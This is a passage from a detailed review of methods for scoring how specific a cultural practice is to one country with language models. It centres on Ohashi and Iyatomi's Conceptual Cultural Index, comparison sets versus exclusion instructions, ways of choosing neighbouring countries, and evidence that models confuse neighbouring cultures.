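| Portuguese | Japan | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Portuguese | Brazil | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Real results would probably be a mixture. The effect of language is the average score where language and country match minus the average where they don't. Scores that stay high in all four rows show habit. Eriksson and colleagues used the same kind of crossed design for everyday norms. It would be sensible to calculate the index for the four combinations too, and to add a prompt with "N/A" in place of the sentence. A model that follows its instructions should give that prompt about 0.5, so a score of 0.8 would point to a habit.

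### Sorting benchmark questions

Ohashi and Iyatomi also used the index to find out how much of two Japanese benchmarks is really about Japan. They used the development set of JCommonsenseQA, which has 1,119 multiple-choice questions, and the test set of JCommonsenseMorality, which has 3,992 sentences that a model must judge as morally acceptable or not. gpt-oss-20b gave each item a generality score based on the item and its correct answer.

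Many of the items were general, with an index of at most 0.1 for 52% of the questions in JCommonsenseQA and 81% of the sentences in JCommonsenseMorality. A model can therefore do well on either benchmark without knowing much about Japan.

Three other models' accuracy on the items tended to fall as the index rose. Ohashi and Iyatomi report accuracy in index steps of 0.1, but some steps contain fewer than 20 items, so the table combines all items above 0.5.

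| Model | JCommonsenseQA, index up to 0.1 | JCommonsenseQA, index above 0.5 | JCommonsenseMorality, index up to 0.1 | JCommonsenseMorality, index above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 94.0% | 86.8% | 84.6% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 89.9% | 81.4% | 83.6% | 69.5% |
| llm-jp 3.1 | 96.7% | 94.3% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The Japanese model lost much less accuracy than the other two. On JCommonsenseQA, its lead over Qwen grew from 2.7 percentage points on the general questions to 7.5 on the more specific ones. This pattern is evidence that the index measures something real, because the questions are older than GPT-5 and the model that supplied the scores was not one of the three that answered them.

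llm-jp's better results on questions about Japanese customs don't prove that the index measures culture. Those questions probably also contain rarer Japanese words, which llm-jp would handle better too. It is also unclear what the generality score means for a moral judgement. In an invented example, a model asked to rate how common "he kept the wallet: wrong" is in France could be rating how often people keep wallets or how many people disapprove of it.

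### Subtracting or dividing

The index could divide the two frequencies instead of subtracting one from the other. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) do this in *Stereotypes* to explain how people form beliefs about groups. They call a trait representative of a group if its frequency there is much higher, as a ratio, than in a comparison group. Representative traits come to mind easily, so people overestimate how common they are. For example, only 10% of Irish people have red hair, but many people picture the Irish as red-haired because red hair is even rarer elsewhere.

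The two measures can rank practices in opposite orders, as these invented figures show:

| Practice | Target group | Comparison group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare local rite | 10% | 1% | 0.09 | 10 |
| Widespread habit | 90% | 45% | 0.45 | 2 |
| Slightly more common habit | 59% | 50% | 0.09 | 1.2 |

Scoring by difference makes the widespread habit the most specific practice, and the rare rite no more specific than the last practice in the table. The rare rite comes out well ahead if the practices are scored by ratio instead.

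Which measure is better depends on the question. The ratio measures how strongly a practice identifies a group. If the two groups are the same size, someone who performs the rite is ten times as likely to belong to the target group as to the other. The difference measures how far a practice sets ordinary life in the two groups apart. The rite contributes little to that separation because most members of the target group have never performed it.

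Sorting benchmark questions by the difference can seriously underrate practices found in only part of a country. A festival in a single Japanese prefecture may be unknown abroad and require a great deal of local knowledge, but its index will be close to zero if generality scores reflect the share of Japanese people who take part. The same would be true of southern India's bull contests with India as the target. Selecting questions about a country by their high index would therefore tend to exclude its regional and minority cultures.

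Subtraction, however, is much less sensitive to errors in the model's estimates. If a model adds 0.05 to both scores for the rare rite, the difference is still 0.09, but the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. If it rounds the lower score from 0.01 to zero, the difference rises to 0.10 and the ratio is undefined. Models estimate small frequencies so poorly that a plain ratio would be hard to trust. A user could calculate the difference and then look separately at practices with a low score in the target country and almost none elsewhere.

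Ohashi and Iyatomi also tried taking the exponential of each generality score, dividing the target's by the total and using the logarithm of the result. They dropped this formula because the results were nearly the same for every sentence. With 19 countries, even a practice with a score of 1 in Japan and 0 everywhere else would get only 0.31. With four countries it would get 0.46, so scores would also depend on the number of countries.

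Bordalo and colleagues also found that people's beliefs about a group depend on what it is compared with. In a laboratory experiment, they showed participants one group of everyday objects next to another. When they changed only the second group, participants' estimates of the first shifted towards whatever now set it apart. This was an error because the question was about the first group alone, whereas a judgement of how specific a practice is to one culture has to depend on the comparison.

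### One prompt for all countries, or one for each

Ohashi and Iyatomi list all the countries in one prompt, whereas CAIRe, a metric for images (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2025), scores each culture separately. It first matches an image to an entry in a database of six million concepts and fetches the entry's Wikipedia article. A model then rates how relevant the image is to one named culture, from 1 ("not relevant") to 5 ("highly relevant"). This is repeated for every culture on the user's list, which can include religions, cities or ethnic groups as well as countries.

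CAIRe measures relevance, so an image of brush calligraphy could get a 5 for both Japan and China. It doesn't measure whether calligraphy is specific to either, although a user could calculate that by putting its ratings into the CCI formula. Unlike the CCI, CAIRe has been compared with human ratings. People in ten countries rated 400 images for relevance to their own country, and the best version of CAIRe had a correlation with their ratings of 0.66 for real photographs and 0.56 for generated images. A similar set of human ratings for sentences would show whether scores in the middle of the CCI scale are meaningful.

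Putting every country in one prompt lets the model compare Japan with France directly and use the scale consistently, whereas a model given one country at a time may rate each of them generously. It also means that three runs take only three prompts per sentence, while separate prompts for 19 countries would take 57.

However, the answers may influence each other. A model that has just given ten countries 0.05 may give Japan 0.95 for contrast, or keep giving 0.05 because it has been doing so. Ohashi and Iyatomi try to prevent this by telling the model to treat the countries independently and not to normalise the scores across them. The method is meant to reduce reliance on instructions, but here it still depends on one, and they don't test whether that instruction works.

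Separate prompts have their own biases. In an early version of CAIRe, Yayavaram and colleagues scored each culture by the probability that a model would complete a sentence with its name. Australia scored higher than Suriname whatever the image showed, presumably because Australia appears far more often in the models' training text. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting part of the score each name received in a prompt without an image or article, but ratings from 1 to 5 worked better overall.

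A similar correction would suit the index. A user could score a few hundred general sentences, calculate each country's average index and subtract it from that country's later scores. For Llama 3.1, this would lower the typical general sentence's score from about 0.65 to around zero. The correction would make a threshold meaningful and allow fairer comparisons between countries. It would not improve the AUC, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the sentences in the same order.

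Whether the model scores countries in one prompt or in separate prompts matters most when the user changes the comparison set. With separate prompts, Japan's generality score doesn't depend on the other countries on the list, so replacing France with China can affect only the average that the formula subtracts. With a single prompt, the new list may also change the model's estimate for Japan. Users can check by comparing Japan's score under both lists before they interpret any change in the index.

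## Telling the model to discount what neighbours share, or adding the neighbours to the comparison

A user who wants to keep China's and South Korea's customs out of a judgement about Japan can tell the model to discount them, or can add the two countries to the comparison set. Only Ohashi and Iyatomi seem to have tried both methods on the same sentences, using their 200 about Japanese customs and 200 about ordinary events.

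To test the instruction, they added a sentence to the direct scoring prompt telling the model not to treat a practice as specific to the target if it was "also common in neighboring or culturally adjacent countries". To test comparison, they calculated the Conceptual Cultural Index (CCI) with two sets of countries. One was the United States, Brazil and France, and the other was the United States, China and South Korea.

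The table gives the median scores for the sentences about Japanese customs.

| Model | Direct scoring, no instruction | Direct scoring, with instruction | CCI against Brazil, France, US | CCI against China, South Korea, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.815 | 0.980 | 0.833 | 0.633 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.980 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.933 | 0.331 |
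| llm-jp 3.1 13B | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.792 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.817 | 0.697 |

The instruction to discount what neighbours share left three of the five medians unchanged. It lowered the median for gpt-oss, as intended, but raised it for Qwen, even though it gives only reasons to lower a score. Changing the countries in the comparison lowered the median in all five models. Ohashi and Iyatomi conclude that an instruction alone is a poor way to control cultural scope and that the comparison set works as intended.

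For gpt-oss, the best model in the test, the two methods worked about equally well. The instruction lowered its median by 0.105, and changing the countries lowered it by 0.120. The medians have no margins of error, so the difference of 0.015 could be due to chance.

The test was also slightly unfair to the instruction. A model that scores directly may already discount what neighbours share without being told to, whereas the set with Brazil and France leaves the neighbours out by design. The list of 19 G20 countries, which includes China and South Korea, is a fairer starting point for the index. Moving from that list to the short one with the neighbours still lowered the median in every model, by 0.077 to 0.430.

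### How a long list hides the neighbours

Suppose everyone in Japan, China and South Korea follows a practice and nobody elsewhere does. If Japan is compared with the other 18 countries on the G20 list, the average generality score is 2/18, so Japan's index is 1 − 0.111 = 0.889. Comparing Japan with China, South Korea and the United States gives an average of 2/3 and an index of 0.333. Comparing it with Brazil, France and the United States gives an average of zero and an index of 1.

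If k of the n comparison countries fully share a practice and the rest lack it, the index is 1 − k/n. The table shows the index for several idealised practices.

| Who follows the practice | CCI against 18 countries | CCI against China, South Korea, US | CCI against Brazil, France, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan and South Korea | 0.944 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Japan, China and South Korea | 0.889 | 0.333 | 1 |
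| Every country except the US | 0.056 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Every country | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 18 countries in the comparison, the neighbours barely affect the score, because China counts for one eighteenth of the average, as much as Argentina. A practice that everyone in Japan, China and South Korea follows, and nobody elsewhere does, gets 0.889. A practice that 89% of Japanese people followed, and nobody else did, would get about the same score.

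On a short list, each country counts for a third of the score, so one unusual country can distort the result. Measuring temperature in Celsius is normal in Japan and nearly every other country, but not in the United States. It scores 0.333 against either short list, so when the list includes the neighbours, it looks as distinctively Japanese as a custom found only in East Asia.

### Subtracting the highest score instead of the average

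The formula could subtract the highest score in the comparison set instead of the average. Using Celsius would then score zero, as would any practice that Japan fully shares with South Korea, no matter how many other countries were in the set.

The scores on Ohashi and Iyatomi's code page show how this would change two real examples. Qwen's index for scattering beans at Setsubun would fall only from 0.833 to 0.750, because the highest of the other three scores was China's 0.200. With the United States as the target, the index for taking milk out of the refrigerator would fall from 0.042 to zero, because seven other countries also scored 0.950.

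At most one country could then score above zero for any practice. Customs shared across East Asia would not count as specific to any country. This is right if the question is what sets Japan apart from its neighbours, but unhelpful to a Brazilian reading a travel guide.

The larger problem is that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, especially when the list is long. If a practice is equally common in all the comparison countries and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of three estimates is on average 0.085 too high, and the highest of 18 is 0.18 too high. If the model is unsure about just one of the 18 countries and answers 0.5, as instructed, the index for a custom found only in Japan can't exceed 0.5, whereas an index based on the average would lose only 0.028.

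So the highest score is usable only with a few countries for which the model is reliable. A sensible compromise would be to report two numbers: Japan's score minus the highest score among its neighbours, and Japan's score minus the average of some distant countries. The idealised East Asian practice would get 0 and 1, so the reader could see that it is East Asian but not specifically Japanese, which no single number could show.

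The exclusion instruction is closer to using the highest score than to using the average. Taken literally, it means a practice common in China and South Korea isn't specific to Japan at all, so a model that followed it perfectly would score the practice at about zero, not 0.333. The two methods in the experiment therefore had different right answers for shared customs. The similar drops in gpt-oss don't show that the methods scored individual sentences similarly.

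### The argument for comparison

The case for changing the comparison set instead of the wording can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

- **Unpredictable instructions:** models respond unpredictably when a prompt tells them to discount what neighbours share.
- **Lower scores:** adding the neighbours to the comparison set lowers the scores of the target culture's customs.
- **The right scores:** the drop falls on customs that the neighbours really share.
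- **Conclusion:** a user who wants to exclude shared customs should add the neighbours to the comparison set and not rely on an instruction.

The experiment gives some support to the claim about instructions, good support to the claim that scores fall, and very little support to the claim that the right scores fall. The conclusion depends most on the last claim.

### Do models respond unpredictably to the instruction?

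One median rose, one fell and three did not change, but an unchanged median doesn't show that a model ignored the instruction. Suppose a model gives all 200 sentences a score of 0.80, and the instruction correctly lowers the 60 that describe customs neighbours share to 0.20. The median is still 0.80, even though the instruction worked perfectly. Direct scores tend to cluster on a few values, so this could easily happen in practice.

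The instruction also widened the gap between the Japanese and general medians in both models. For llm-jp, the general median fell from 0.785 to 0.700 while the Japanese median stayed at 0.800. For Qwen, the general median stayed at 0.800 while the Japanese median rose from 0.815 to 0.980, so the gap grew from 0.015 to 0.180. The instruction may have helped Qwen to tell Japanese customs from ordinary events while failing at its purpose. For a custom that no neighbour shares, such as throwing beans at Setsubun, the higher score is better.

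Qwen's rise may come from how it handles prohibitions. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the same model 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word. When the model had at least an 80% chance of giving that word without the instruction, it still used the word in 44% of its answers. In 27% of the questions where the prohibition failed, it had made the forbidden word more likely. The exclusion instruction likewise contains the words "specific to the target", which could push a model towards a high score. But the instruction did not raise the median for general sentences, and a forbidden word is not much like a number on a scale, so this is only a guess.

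Larger models have trouble with "not" as well. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions and then negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for only 28.9% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 changed theirs for 48.0% and 60.3%. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If the same is true of cultural judgements, an exclusion instruction will have the least effect on the famous customs that a model most strongly associates with Japan.

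A positive instruction might work better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a model that checks clinical notes, with a prompt that said omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help the model to notice omissions, but with an explicit instruction to report them it found 25.6%, compared with 13.1% when the line was simply gone. The equivalent here would be to tell the model to list the neighbouring countries where a practice is common before it gives a score. (Merely telling a model to disregard something has failed elsewhere too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a finding by Kapetanovic and colleagues that models used as graders drift towards earlier scores they have seen, even when the prompt tells them to disregard those scores.)

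Ohashi and Iyatomi tried only one wording of the instruction. Since irrelevant changes of wording can also change a model's answers, part of Qwen's rise may be unrelated to neighbours. A useful control would be to give the model the opposite instruction, to count a practice as specific even if neighbouring countries share it. If a model understands both instructions, its scores for shared customs should be lower with the original than with the opposite. If both raise the scores equally, the model is reacting to the extra text.

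The premise is therefore plausible for the four smaller models. It is not true of gpt-oss, whose Japanese median fell while its general median stayed at 0.100, as intended. One model can't show that stronger models follow these instructions reliably, but given its result, the experiment offers no evidence against using such instructions with a strong model.

### Do the scores fall when the neighbours are added?

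They did in every model, though this is partly a result of how the index works. If the scores for Japan and the United States stay the same, replacing Brazil and France with China and South Korea lowers the index by a third of this difference:

(China's score + South Korea's score) − (Brazil's score + France's score)

Adding the neighbours lowers the index only if the model rates the practice as more common there than in the other comparison countries. The scores for the milk sentence are a small counterexample. In the 19-country answer on the code page, Brazil and France score higher than China and South Korea, so with Japan as the target, adding the neighbours would raise the index from −0.027 to 0.011.

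For Japanese customs, however, almost any model will rate China and South Korea at least as high as Brazil and France. It can do so with only a vague idea that nearby countries are alike. A fall in the median is then nearly guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that the model knows which customs the neighbours share.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what each model must have assumed. The drop of 0.120 in gpt-oss means that it rated a typical Japanese custom about 0.18 higher in China and South Korea than in Brazil and France. The drop of 0.602 in Swallow implies a difference of about 0.90. (These are approximations, because the difference between two medians is not the median of the differences.)

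### Do the right scores fall?

Each of the 400 sentences is labelled either Japanese or general. Nobody has marked which Japanese customs are also common in China or South Korea, so there is no way to check whether those are the ones that fell.

The general sentences are a partial check. They describe ordinary events, which are about as common in Brazil and France as in China and South Korea, so their scores should barely change when the list does. This table shows how much each median moved.

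| Model | Japanese customs, instruction added | General sentences, instruction added | Japanese customs, neighbours added | General sentences, neighbours added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.165 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | −0.316 | −0.428 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | 0 | 0 | −0.602 | −0.183 |
| llm-jp 3.1 13B | 0 | −0.085 | −0.105 | −0.126 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.105 | 0 | −0.120 | +0.007 |

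In three of the five models, adding the neighbours lowered the scores of general sentences by at least as much as those of Japanese customs. Qwen's medians for the two groups fell by exactly the same amount, so a uniform downward shift would explain its result. Only gpt-oss shows the pattern the argument depends on, in which the scores of Japanese customs fall and those of general sentences stay the same.

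The general scores should be near zero, so their drop was at least in the right direction. Llama's general median fell from 0.711 to 0.283. By the formula, the model must have rated events such as waiting for a train about 0.64 higher in China and South Korea than in Brazil and France. A real difference of that size makes no sense for such ordinary events. More likely, the Japanese text made the events seem East Asian, and including two East Asian countries cancelled part of the bias. This is a real benefit of adding neighbours, but it doesn't come from recognising shared customs.

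Adding the neighbours had similarly mixed effects on the gap between the medians for Japanese and general sentences. The gap widened in Llama (from 0.269 to 0.381) and slightly in llm-jp (from 0.304 to 0.325), stayed at 0.366 in Qwen, and narrowed in gpt-oss (from 0.713 to 0.586) and Swallow (from 0.633 to 0.214). If the index works properly, shared customs should move closer to the general sentences, so some narrowing is a good sign.

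Swallow's index almost certainly fell too far. Its median of 0.331 is nearly the 0.333 that an idealised custom gets when all of China and South Korea share it, so the model treated the typical Japanese custom as equally common in all three countries. Ohashi and Iyatomi had asked GPT-5 for customs such as using the purification basin at a shrine, and it is hard to believe that most of the resulting sentences describe everyday life in China. A user who kept only sentences with an index above 0.5 would discard more than half of the Japanese ones. Swallow specialises in Japanese, so a lack of training on the language doesn't explain the fall, and llm-jp, which also specialises in it, fell by only 0.105.

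Models that make societies look too alike, as those in the everyday norms study by Eriksson and colleagues did, would be expected to overcorrect in this way. Suppose that a custom's true generality is 0.9 in Japan, 0.3 in each of China and South Korea, and zero elsewhere. Its index against the two neighbours and the United States should be 0.7. A model that halves the difference between Japan and its neighbours will give each neighbour 0.6, and the index drops to 0.5. Against 18 countries, the same mistake only lowers the index from 0.867 to 0.833. A long list gives the neighbours less weight, so the index reflects less of what they share with Japan and less of the model's mistakes about them.

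Apart from the medians, the only evidence is a few examples scored by gpt-oss. In the Japanese version of their paper, Ohashi and Iyatomi point to a sentence about calligraphy that scored low with the neighbours in the comparison set and high without them. They also argue that the score for picking up a small bowl and bringing it to one's mouth should not fall too far when the neighbours are added, because neighbouring cultures may regard this as taboo.

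Lifting the bowl is a hard case because it is bad manners in South Korea but normal in China. If everyone in Japan and China does it and nobody in South Korea or the United States does, the correct index is 0.667. The exclusion instruction is unclear here because it refers to neighbouring "countries" without specifying whether one country sharing the habit is enough to exclude it.

A proper test needs a third group of sentences, about customs that raters in Japan, China and South Korea all recognise as common in their own country. The raters would also have to confirm that the customs in the Japanese group are rare in China and South Korea. If either method works, it should lower the scores of the shared customs and leave those of the other two groups unchanged. The natural measure is the AUC for separating customs found only in Japan from shared ones. Ohashi and Iyatomi give no AUC for the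 instruction or for either short list, so it isn't even known how well these conditions separate Japanese customs from general sentences.

### A list of countries is also part of the prompt

One objection is that comparison also depends on the wording of the prompt. The prompt lists the countries, so a change in the index may partly reflect the model's response to a new list and not just the formula.

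This problem is easy to remove. Ohashi and Iyatomi's method sends the model only the countries in the chosen set, but every country in the two short sets is also on the G20 list, so one 19-country answer contains all the numbers needed for both indexes. Calculating both from those answers would keep the generality scores identical and change only the subtraction. It would also show how much of the drop in Swallow, for example, comes from the new prompt.

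The objection also leaves out that a comparison set gives the model less to decide. The model only has to estimate how common a practice is, while an exclusion instruction requires it to decide which countries are neighbours, how common the practice must be there to count, and how far to lower the score.

Users can also check those estimates. If a model gives the shrine basin a score of 0.9 for China, anyone who knows China can see and correct the mistake. This is the strongest reason to prefer comparison even with a model such as gpt-oss.

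### Larger models and other cultures

No one seems to have repeated the neighbour experiment with larger models or with a target culture other than Japan. The closest work is *ScopeBench*, a benchmark by Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) with 2,348 norms from 49 countries and 975 that they treat as universal, such as the ban on torture. They tested 21 models, all in English.

One of their tasks asks whether a norm is "specifically tied" to a country's culture. According to the prompt, this means that people there should be expected to follow the norm, while most other cultures would not generally expect it. This exclusion is milder than Ohashi and Iyatomi's, because a norm shared by only a few neighbours still qualifies. For each norm, the models answered separately about the country it came from, another country in the same region and two countries from other regions. The table shows five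 of the models.

| Model | Rejected the country of origin | Accepted the country in the same region | Accepted at least one of the two distant countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.2% | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

The models that accepted the fewest neighbours also rejected the most countries of origin, so much of the difference between models comes from how strict they are rather than how much they know. As with Swallow's scores, the danger is that a method can exclude the neighbours simply by excluding nearly everything. The explanation in the question may have made the models strict, but Liang and colleagues did not test the question without it, so its effect is unknown.

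All 21 models accepted the one country in the same region more often than either of the two distant ones, so confusion between neighbours is not limited to small models or to Japan. Some of the answers counted as errors are probably correct, though. For example, the benchmark labels the taboo against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice as Chinese. People in Japan observe it too, so a model that accepts Japan is right but gets marked wrong. The annotators checked that the norms were specific to a culture, but the benchmark doesn't list the other countries that share each one.

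Liang and colleagues also asked about the norm's origin in a single multiple-choice question, with the four countries, "universal" and "none of the above" as options. With separate questions, 11 models mistakenly chose the same-region country less often than with the single question, and the other 10 did so more often. The rate fell from 11.2% to 7.6% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 15.2% to 24.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. What is asked differs slightly between the two formats, so the presentation may not be the whole cause. Still, the result is a reason to test the index on a new model with all the countries in one prompt and with one prompt for each before relying on its results for the neighbours.

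## Which cultures count as neighbours

Comparing a culture with its neighbours requires deciding which cultures count as neighbours. For Japan, Ohashi and Iyatomi chose China and South Korea without giving a reason. Few readers would object, but Taiwan and Russia, which holds islands visible from Hokkaido, were also options. If Russia had replaced China, calligraphy would probably have come out as more Japanese.

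The choice of neighbours also determines which customs lose points. Including Spain in Mexico's comparison set makes Catholic customs such as Holy Week processions look less Mexican, and including Guatemala does the same for corn tortillas.

### Border, language, history and overlap

Cultures can count as neighbours by at least four criteria: a shared border, a shared language, a shared history or religion, and measured overlap in what people do. For the last, *BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared people's answers to questions about daily life in 16 countries and regions. The table applies the four criteria to some hard cases.

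| Pair | Land border | Common language | Common history or religion | Overlap of everyday answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Mexico | No | Spanish | Spanish empire, Catholicism | Among the top three pairs |
| Britain and the United States | No | English | British empire, Protestantism | Among the top three pairs |
| Algeria and Saudi Arabia | No | Arabic | Islam | No data for Saudi Arabia |
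| Japan and South Korea | No | None | Buddhism, Chinese learning, Japanese colonial rule | No data for Japan |

Requiring a land border would exclude all four pairs, even Japan and South Korea, which hardly anyone would leave out. Requiring a shared language would exclude only Japan and South Korea. Requiring a shared history or religion would include all four pairs, but this criterion has no obvious limit, since it would also make the Philippines a neighbour of Spain and Nigeria a neighbour of Britain.

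Algeria and Saudi Arabia are the pair most likely to seem more alike than they are. They share a religion and a written language, yet Eriksson and colleagues found differences in everyday norms between people who answered the same Arabic questionnaire. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) warns that some dataset builders may assume, without offering evidence, that Arab countries resemble each other. The dataset in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) divides 13 Arab countries into North Africa, the Nile Valley, the Levant and the Gulf, which would put Algeria and Saudi Arabia in different groups.

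That study also tested whether examples from one Arab country improve a model's answers about the others, which could serve as a further criterion for choosing neighbours. Examples from Jordan, Libya, Morocco or Tunisia raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, but the results vary too much to choose neighbours by. Single results for these countries ranged from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 34, depending on the model and method, and some of the gain may come from showing the model the format of the questions.

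### Counting the answers people have in common

BLEND is the most direct of these measures because it covers practices. It has 500 questions on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack. Usually, five people from each place answered each question, giving up to three short answers. Reviewers then removed answers based on misunderstandings, merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and translated everything into English.

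Myung and colleagues measured the overlap between two countries by counting the words that appeared in both countries' English answers to each question. They first reduced the words to their dictionary forms, called lemmas, so that "eggs" matches "egg". If people in one country say they eat rice, eggs and soup for breakfast, and people in another say bread and an egg, the count for that question is one. They then averaged the counts over the questions.

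Indonesia and West Java, a province of Indonesia, had the highest overlap, followed by the American–British and Spanish–Mexican pairs. Overlap was lowest between Northern Nigeria and each of Greece, Ethiopia and South Korea. The pairs with the most overlap are unsurprising, which is some reassurance that the method works.

However, the count favours long answers. Two countries that each give nine words and share three score higher than two countries that both give the same two words. Dividing by the number of distinct lemmas across the two sets of answers would correct this. Matching words can also refer to different practices, since an American and a Briton may both answer "football" and mean different sports. The American and British answers probably also matched more often because they needed no translation. The researchers removed questions that could apply to only one country, so the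 overlap gives little information about practices unique to one place.

### Distance in a survey of values

A much larger set of measurements comes from Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. They used answers to the World Values Survey from 170,247 people in 80 countries, and borrowed a formula that population geneticists use to measure how far two populations differ:

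distance = (H total − H within) ÷ H total

Here, H total is the chance that two people drawn at random from both countries together give different answers to a question, and H within is the same chance for two people from the same country. Suppose two countries are the same size, and two thirds of people answer yes in one and one third in the other. Half of all the people then answer yes, so H total is 0.5. Within either country, the chance of different answers is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.444. The distance is (0.5 − 0.444) ÷ 0.5 = 0.11. It would be zero if the same share of people said yes in both countries, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no. Muthukrishna and colleagues average this distance over all the questions.

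In these results, a shared border is a poor guide to cultural closeness. Mexico borders the United States, but its cultural distance from it (0.077) is larger than Britain's (0.046) or Australia's (0.035). Pakistan borders China but is farther from it (0.240) than Britain is (0.172). Muthukrishna and colleagues also explain why two popular substitutes for cultural distance mislead. Language trees can't separate Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Genetic distance puts Hong Kong far closer to China than to Britain, although a century of British rule left it culturally similar to both.

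Two countries at similar distances from a third are not necessarily close to each other. Spain is 0.074 from the United States and 0.137 from China, while Mexico is 0.077 and 0.138. Sweden and Colombia are also at similar distances from both reference countries, yet they are 0.261 apart, more than the United States and Egypt (0.234). The distance between Spain and Mexico therefore has to be calculated from their own answers, which anyone can do with the published code.

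The figures for Japan are a bigger problem for picking neighbours this way. Japan is 0.118 from China and 0.115 from the United States, and the margins of error overlap, so on this measure the United States is as much Japan's neighbour as China is. That may be right for opinions about politics, religion and family, which make up much of the survey, but it is plainly wrong for writing, food and festivals. A measure of distance is useful for choosing neighbours only if it covers the kind of practice being judged.

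### Turning distances into weights

A comparison set need not treat countries as either neighbours or not. The Conceptual Cultural Index gives every comparison country the same weight, but a user could replace the plain average with a weighted one:

weighted index = p(target) − [w₁ × p(country 1) + … + wₙ × p(country n)]

p is again the generality score, and the weights w add up to 1. Closer countries should get larger weights if the aim is to discount what neighbours share, and smaller weights if the aim is to describe a culture to distant foreigners.

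The weights could come from the square roots of survey distances. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that their scale is not linear, so a distance of 0.6 does not represent twice the cultural difference of 0.3. In the example above, a gap of 33 percentage points gave a distance of 0.11, and a gap of 67 points around the same average would give 0.44. The square root of the distance is roughly proportional to the gap between countries. With China as the target, the table uses weights proportional to 1 divided by this square root.

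| Comparison country | Distance from China | Equal weight | Distance-based weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.073 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Germany | 0.114 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Japan | 0.118 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Brazil | 0.159 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

If everyone in China, South Korea and Japan follows a practice and nobody in Germany or Brazil does, the index is 0.50 with equal weights and 0.45 with distance-based weights, so the weights hardly matter. Japan gets slightly less weight than Germany. A steeper formula would give South Korea more weight, but with these distances, Japan would still not get more weight than Germany under any formula that favours closer countries. BLEND's overlap would be a better source of weights for everyday practices if it covered more countries.

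### Models mix up neighbours

The choice of neighbours matters more because models can fail to keep neighbouring cultures apart. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* compares human and model recipes for 500 dishes, each with human versions from 19 countries on average. Eight open models wrote versions for other countries, such as a Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous. Human versions tended to differ more from the original when the two countries were further apart in values, language, religion or geography. The two measures of difference that followed this pattern most closely in human recipes had almost no relationship with distance, or a reversed one, in the models' recipes.

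The models also put the wrong country in the recipe's title, and 15 to 40% of the attributions were wrong even when the prompt named the country. Most mistakes confused countries in the same region. The most common were China instead of Taiwan or Japan, Italy or Mexico instead of Spain, and Morocco instead of Tunisia. So Spain and Mexico, one of the hard cases, are also a pair that models confuse, even though an ocean separates them.

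The error rates may be too high. The researchers set a strong penalty on repeated words, which in the software they used normally also covers words in the prompt. This could have made a model less likely to repeat "Taiwanese" and more likely to write "Chinese". But the penalty doesn't explain why the mistakes favoured countries with well-known cuisines.

The same confusion appears with photographs of Azerbaijani food. In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) showed three models photographs from five countries. All three identified Azerbaijani dishes more often than the country itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that dishes such as plov and kebabs look much like those of Turkey, the Middle East and the rest of the Caucasus. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which required the exact name of the country but accepted any adequate name for the dish. The models also relied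 on the people in the pictures. When the researchers edited a person's face to suggest another ethnicity, GPT-4o's accuracy in naming Azerbaijan fell by more than 40 percentage points in some cases, even though the food or clothes were the same.

Myung and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong answers and found that many of those about Azerbaijan described other countries in the Caucasus, while most of those about North Korea were written from a South Korean point of view. In 18% of the North Korean cases, GPT-4 used words that only South Koreans use.

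There are signs of this inside models too. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) trained a second model to describe in words what each layer of a small open model represents while it answers a question about a culture. Before the right culture appeared, the descriptions often mentioned its region or a similar culture. Llama's most frequent wrong cultures included North Africa, France and Morocco for Algeria, and Russia, Turkey and Kazakhstan for Azerbaijan. Japan came first for every country, so it is a default rather than a neighbour. Saudi Arabia, which is Arabic-speaking like Algeria, was not among Algeria's top five, so a user who picked Algeria's neighbours by language could miss the countries that the model is most likely to confuse with it.

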